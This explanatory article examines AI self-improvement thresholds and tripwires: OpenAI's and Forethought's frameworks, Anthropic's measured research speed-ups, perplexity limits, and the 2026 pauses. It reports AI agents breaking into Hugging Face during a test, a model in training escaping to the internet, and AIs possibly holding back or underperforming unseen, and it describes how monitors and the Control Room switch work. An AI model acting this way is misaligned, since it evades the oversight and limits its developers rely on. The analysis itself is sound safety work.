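Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks the outcome depends on whether an AI recognises the risk before it can align a successor. If it does, it will pause until it has solved that problem, and otherwise it will never pause. He expects AIs to recognise the risk first, because most people can follow the argument, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, at least if AIs can influence it.

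People may not give AIs a say in whether stronger ones get built. Salib accepts that humans could keep building stronger AIs themselves, and his argument doesn't cover AI tools that have no model of their own goals. Such tools may be enough to keep progress going. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, improved its own code because its makers had set up a process that prompted it to.

If Salib's plateau occurred, a growth chart wouldn't show whether the AI was choosing not to improve or was unable to. Once an AI that had been holding back learned to align a successor, it would have no more reason to wait, and by Salib's account it would improve as far as it could. Until that day, the developer would have a long record of slow growth and no sign that the AI had been waiting.

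## Which growth thresholds do AI developers use now?

People direct the work of building better AI, but AI does a growing share of it, so developers track how much faster their research goes with AI's help than it did before. Like Yudkowsky's counter, this measure compares the current pace of improvement with an earlier one, though someone has to decide how much progress counts as a year's worth. As far as outsiders know, no developer has connected such a measure to an automatic switch, so people decide what happens when a company crosses its threshold.

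### An early sketch

The idea was already in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment. The last of its six proposed tripwires concerns research on AI itself. An AI would cross it by doing all the work of a top company's main research teams at about the same cost, or by dramatically accelerating progress, by any means, compared with 2022–2024. The second condition covers an AI that works quite differently from a human researcher but speeds up the humans just as much. Karnofsky worried mainly about scale. The leading teams probably had no more than a few hundred researchers each, and an AI that could stand in for them might be equivalent to adding hundreds of thousands.

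Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published policies with thresholds by then. Google DeepMind called its thresholds "critical capability levels". Karnofsky thought all three policies left a lot of room for interpretation about how to test for a dangerous ability. He suggested pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. An AI that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, but the developer would have no practical way left to find out and should probably act as if the AI had it.

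### OpenAI's fivefold threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for self-improvement. The April 2025 version still appears to be the latest, although the company announced a rewrite in August 2026.

| Level | Test | Required action |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024 | Security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard |
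| Critical, leading indicator | "a superhuman research-scientist agent" | "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
| Critical, lagging indicator | A "generational model improvement" in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", "sustainably for several months" | The same halt |

Either indicator is enough for the Critical level, which OpenAI describes as recursive self-improvement (fully automated AI research). Its example of a generational improvement is the step between two of its reasoning models, o1 and o3, sped up to take four weeks. This implies that such a step took about 20 weeks in 2024. OpenAI fears that much faster progress would produce new risks before it could identify them with its existing oversight. This concern is similar to Yudkowsky's reason for wanting a controlled ascent.

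OpenAI makes the decision internally. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, makes recommendations, the top leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI would also write the standard for ending the halt. The framework recognises that a model might underperform on purpose. If the testers can't overcome this, they are to use a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

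### How late would the alarm come?

A 2026 LessWrong post, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that both indicators come too late. The leading indicator requires an AI that already does research better than the best humans, and the lagging one requires months of very fast progress before anyone can confirm it. If "several months" means six, a company working at five times its 2024 pace makes 2.5 years of ordinary progress in that time, which the post rounds to about three years.

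The delay depends on both how long the developer waits and the speed it waits for. The last column of the table leaves out progress the company would have made anyway.

| Speed and waiting time | Progress before confirmation | Progress beyond the ordinary pace |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times as fast for 3 months | 1.25 years | 1 year |
| 5 times as fast for 6 months | 2.5 years | 2 years |
| 2 times as fast for 6 months | 1 year | 6 months |
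| 2 times as fast for 12 months | 2 years | 1 year |
| 2 times as fast for 18 months | 3 years | 1.5 years |

These figures are based on research jumping straight to the higher speed and staying there. If it instead sped up evenly over a year from the ordinary pace to five times that pace, the company would make three years of progress before the six months began. By the time it confirmed the threshold, it would have made 5.5 years of progress in a year and a half. The critic also expects research to accelerate quickly from five times the old pace to ten or twenty times.

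The post also argues that nobody can measure the lagging indicator. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to compare one release with another, or specify the number of months. The critic cites Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly better pre-training methods raise efficiency, which has a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, and suggests that a fivefold speed-up might be within the measurement error.

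The figures given don't support a claim that strong. If a developer measured both the old pace and the new one with independent errors of this size, the ratio between them could be wrong by a factor of about 2.3 in either direction. A measured fivefold speed-up would almost certainly reflect a real speed-up of at least twofold, but a measured twofold speed-up might be entirely measurement error. The lower threshold that the critic wants OpenAI to use would give an earlier warning, but the same error would make that warning much harder to trust. The critic makes a stronger point in adding that recent gains have come largely from post-training and tools, whose progress researchers measure even less precisely.

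Two more criticisms concern who evaluates the risk and how OpenAI may respond to competitors. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, its safety documentation listed outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. The framework also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without similar protection. OpenAI must first acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the rival and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. When the clause appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that it would allow OpenAI to release a model with "critical risk", whereas the company had previously promised to release nothing above "medium risk".

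### A halt at two months

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes a simpler rule that would halt development when an independent body finds that an AI's 50% time horizon on METR's tests has passed two months. The critic chose two months because a good researcher takes about that long to write a paper that a leading AI conference accepts. The critic admits that the number is somewhat arbitrary, but the purpose is to commit to a definite limit in advance.

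The rule is much clearer than OpenAI's, but METR would struggle to apply it. METR called its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, roughly 22 times as long. Near the limit, whether a company had to stop could also depend on how cheating is counted, which made a large difference for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The critic also expects the world to have roughly two years to prepare, with horizons doubling every three and a half months. METR counts working time, so a two-month horizon is about 350 hours. Reaching that from 16 hours takes about four and a half doublings, or about 16 months. The wait comes to nearly two years only if the two months include nights and weekends.

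One reader replied that stopping immediately would be better, because each new model makes a later pause harder and companies can't be trusted to keep a promise to pause. The critic agreed that an immediate pause would be ideal but thought people would more readily accept a future limit.

### Forethought's threefold threshold

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a self-described rough research note, sets the danger level at a threefold speed-up in software progress. This includes better algorithms, data, prompts and tools, but not gains from using more chips. Suppose better methods used to halve the computing power needed to train a given model every 12 months. At three times the speed, they would halve it every four months, reducing it to one-eighth after a year. Forethought compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year without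 extra training compute, except that the starting point would be a far more capable system.

Forethought wants developers to act before that point, and gives them two warning signs. The first is a twofold speed-up in software progress, which a developer would measure every two months. The threshold is three years of progress in 18 months, with AI as a plausible cause. The long period guards against mistaking a lucky run for a trend. If AI is very likely to be the cause, one year of progress in six months is enough.

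The speed-up in progress could suddenly rise from twofold to threefold before the first sign appeared, so the second sign is a test of what the AI can do alone. A developer might choose ten research tasks and argue that an AI that can't do five of them couldn't speed up progress threefold. The test only has to be easy enough that any AI capable of a threefold speed-up would pass it, so it doesn't have to measure the speed-up accurately.

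A developer that sees either sign should pause unless it already has strong protections. Forethought's list of protections includes security that can keep out a state's spies, monitoring good enough to stop an AI from sabotaging its successors, and an outside organisation that must approve any decision to speed up. It also includes a speed limit, where the company works out how fast it could safely advance and promises to go no faster. The company could break the limit if keeping it would mean falling behind a clearly less cautious rival. This exception is much like the one in OpenAI's framework, and several companies could claim it at once, each citing another as the less cautious rival.

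### Has Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Anthropic's threshold is a twofold speed-up, according to the LessWrong critique of OpenAI. But crossing it would not necessarily make the company halt development. In February 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

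Anthropic has published two kinds of evidence about its research. One is an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude models "lead" under human supervision. By the company's figures, this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The index shows a rapid change in how people work, but it can't be converted directly into a speed-up. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the other 74% at their old pace, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the work that people lead, which the index doesn't capture. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a change in how those models rate could also move the index.

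The other kind of evidence is an estimate of the speed-up itself. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the company's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a figure of 1.5 times or more, and its documentation for a later model, Haiku 5.5, gave about 1.7. Neither figure established a twofold acceleration. After 11 weeks at the company, METR later estimated a speed-up of roughly two times in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher partly because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

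Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's result varies considerably with the method. The table also includes figures from The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

| Method | Estimated speed-up | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | The Indian Express |
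| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Lorica |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times | Lorica |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) | Infobae |
| Staff's ratings of their own productivity | About 12 times | The Indian Express |

The staff's ratings came from informal polls about the newest internal model and were twice as high as those for an earlier model a few months before. Infobae reports that METR treated them as very weak evidence because staff put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A researcher who writes code twelve times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish. If Anthropic had relied on these polls, it would have concluded that it had passed even OpenAI's fivefold threshold.

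The benchmark scores are better evidence, but they come from tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving faster on those than on ordinary work. METR also warns that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If training compute kept growing at its old rate, software progress must have more than doubled for total progress to double. For illustration, if compute and software had each contributed half of the earlier progress, software's contribution would have had to triple. Forethought calls a tripling dangerous, although it compares with an earlier period. Whether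 an acceleration crosses a threshold can therefore depend on whether the threshold refers to total progress or to software progress alone.

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded from the report and Anthropic's policy that the company appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. METR's range includes speed-ups well below twofold, so the question is still open. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say how much. In his statement, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. He also defended the heavy redactions, saying that explaining what drove the speed-up would help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions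 leave the company to judge whether it has crossed a threshold that it wrote itself.

### A limit on how well models predict text

OpenAI's chief scientist has since proposed a threshold on the level of ability instead of the speed of research. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. Lower values are better. OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next.

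GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. After it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, its systems began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another. If these scores are natural logarithms, GPT-4 gave the correct next piece of text a typical probability of 40% and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%, so a gain of seven percentage points accompanied a very large change in what the models could do.

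This is the most direct attempt by a developer to deal with abilities that nobody thought to test for. Pachocki expects more such abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7, but OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. He proposes shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports the plan and would make being able to monitor a model the main condition for passing the first limit.

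Pachocki himself lists four weaknesses of perplexity, according to Mint's *Explained*. Companies use different texts for training and testing, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It misses gains made after pre-training, such as those from reasoning step by step. Nobody knows the lowest possible value, and as models approach it, ever smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

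The third weakness matters most for a system that can rewrite its own harness. The fourth affects any rule about speed. OpenAI's curve already steepened in 2026, and the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation.

### What caused the pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic held back training in 2026, but neither said that a measure of general growth was the reason.

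| Date | What stopped | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| July and August, OpenAI | Some uses of its leading models in research, then two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | A break-in by its own AI agents, and signs of critical cyber ability |
| September, OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model in training reached the internet |
| Late November, Anthropic | The start of pre-training for its next model, for at least six weeks | Stronger security and alignment |

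In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have reached the Critical level of OpenAI's framework, at which the company had promised to pause. On 7 August, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model still in development. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

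OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the August pause to the break-in and the evidence about Astra. The company also kept its largest planned training run on hold. A capability threshold therefore played a part, but it was for hacking. The pause was also partial, since Astra work that met new security requirements continued while many other jobs waited. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching levels the company had imagined in 2023.

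The September pause followed a smaller escape, in which a model in training exploited a configuration error and contacted an outside chatbot, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. Another model monitoring it detected the escape. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

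OpenAI has since built a switch that works much as the early writers on tripwires imagined. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the system, Control Room, which gives every research job an identity number. Before a model produces any output, the software that runs it checks whether the job still has permission. If a monitor triggers a stop, Control Room withdraws that permission and the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, all the jobs stop. The switch sits outside the code that researchers constantly change, which addresses one of Yudkowsky's worries about his counter.

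The monitors look for behaviour such as unauthorised access or data theft, so in Bostrom's terms this is a behaviour tripwire. A model that grew quickly but behaved well would not set it off. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

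OpenAI is also making more work depend on prior approval. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a leading model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. Because work stops unless people approve it, nobody has to notice a surge, but the reviewers still need to know what the model can do.

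Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei moved pre-training from November to January to hold the company to "a higher standard of safety". He called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The announcement came less than a month after METR's report, but Amodei didn't present the delay as a response to a measured speed-up.

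He also proposed limiting self-improvement more directly. A law he supports would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Anthropic has begun a voluntary 14-day wait. If each model had to wait before helping to build the next, a 14-day delay would allow at most 26 rounds of improvement a year, and the law would allow at most four to six. Neither would limit how much a model could gain in one round. The law would also require someone to decide whether a new model was significantly more capable than the last.
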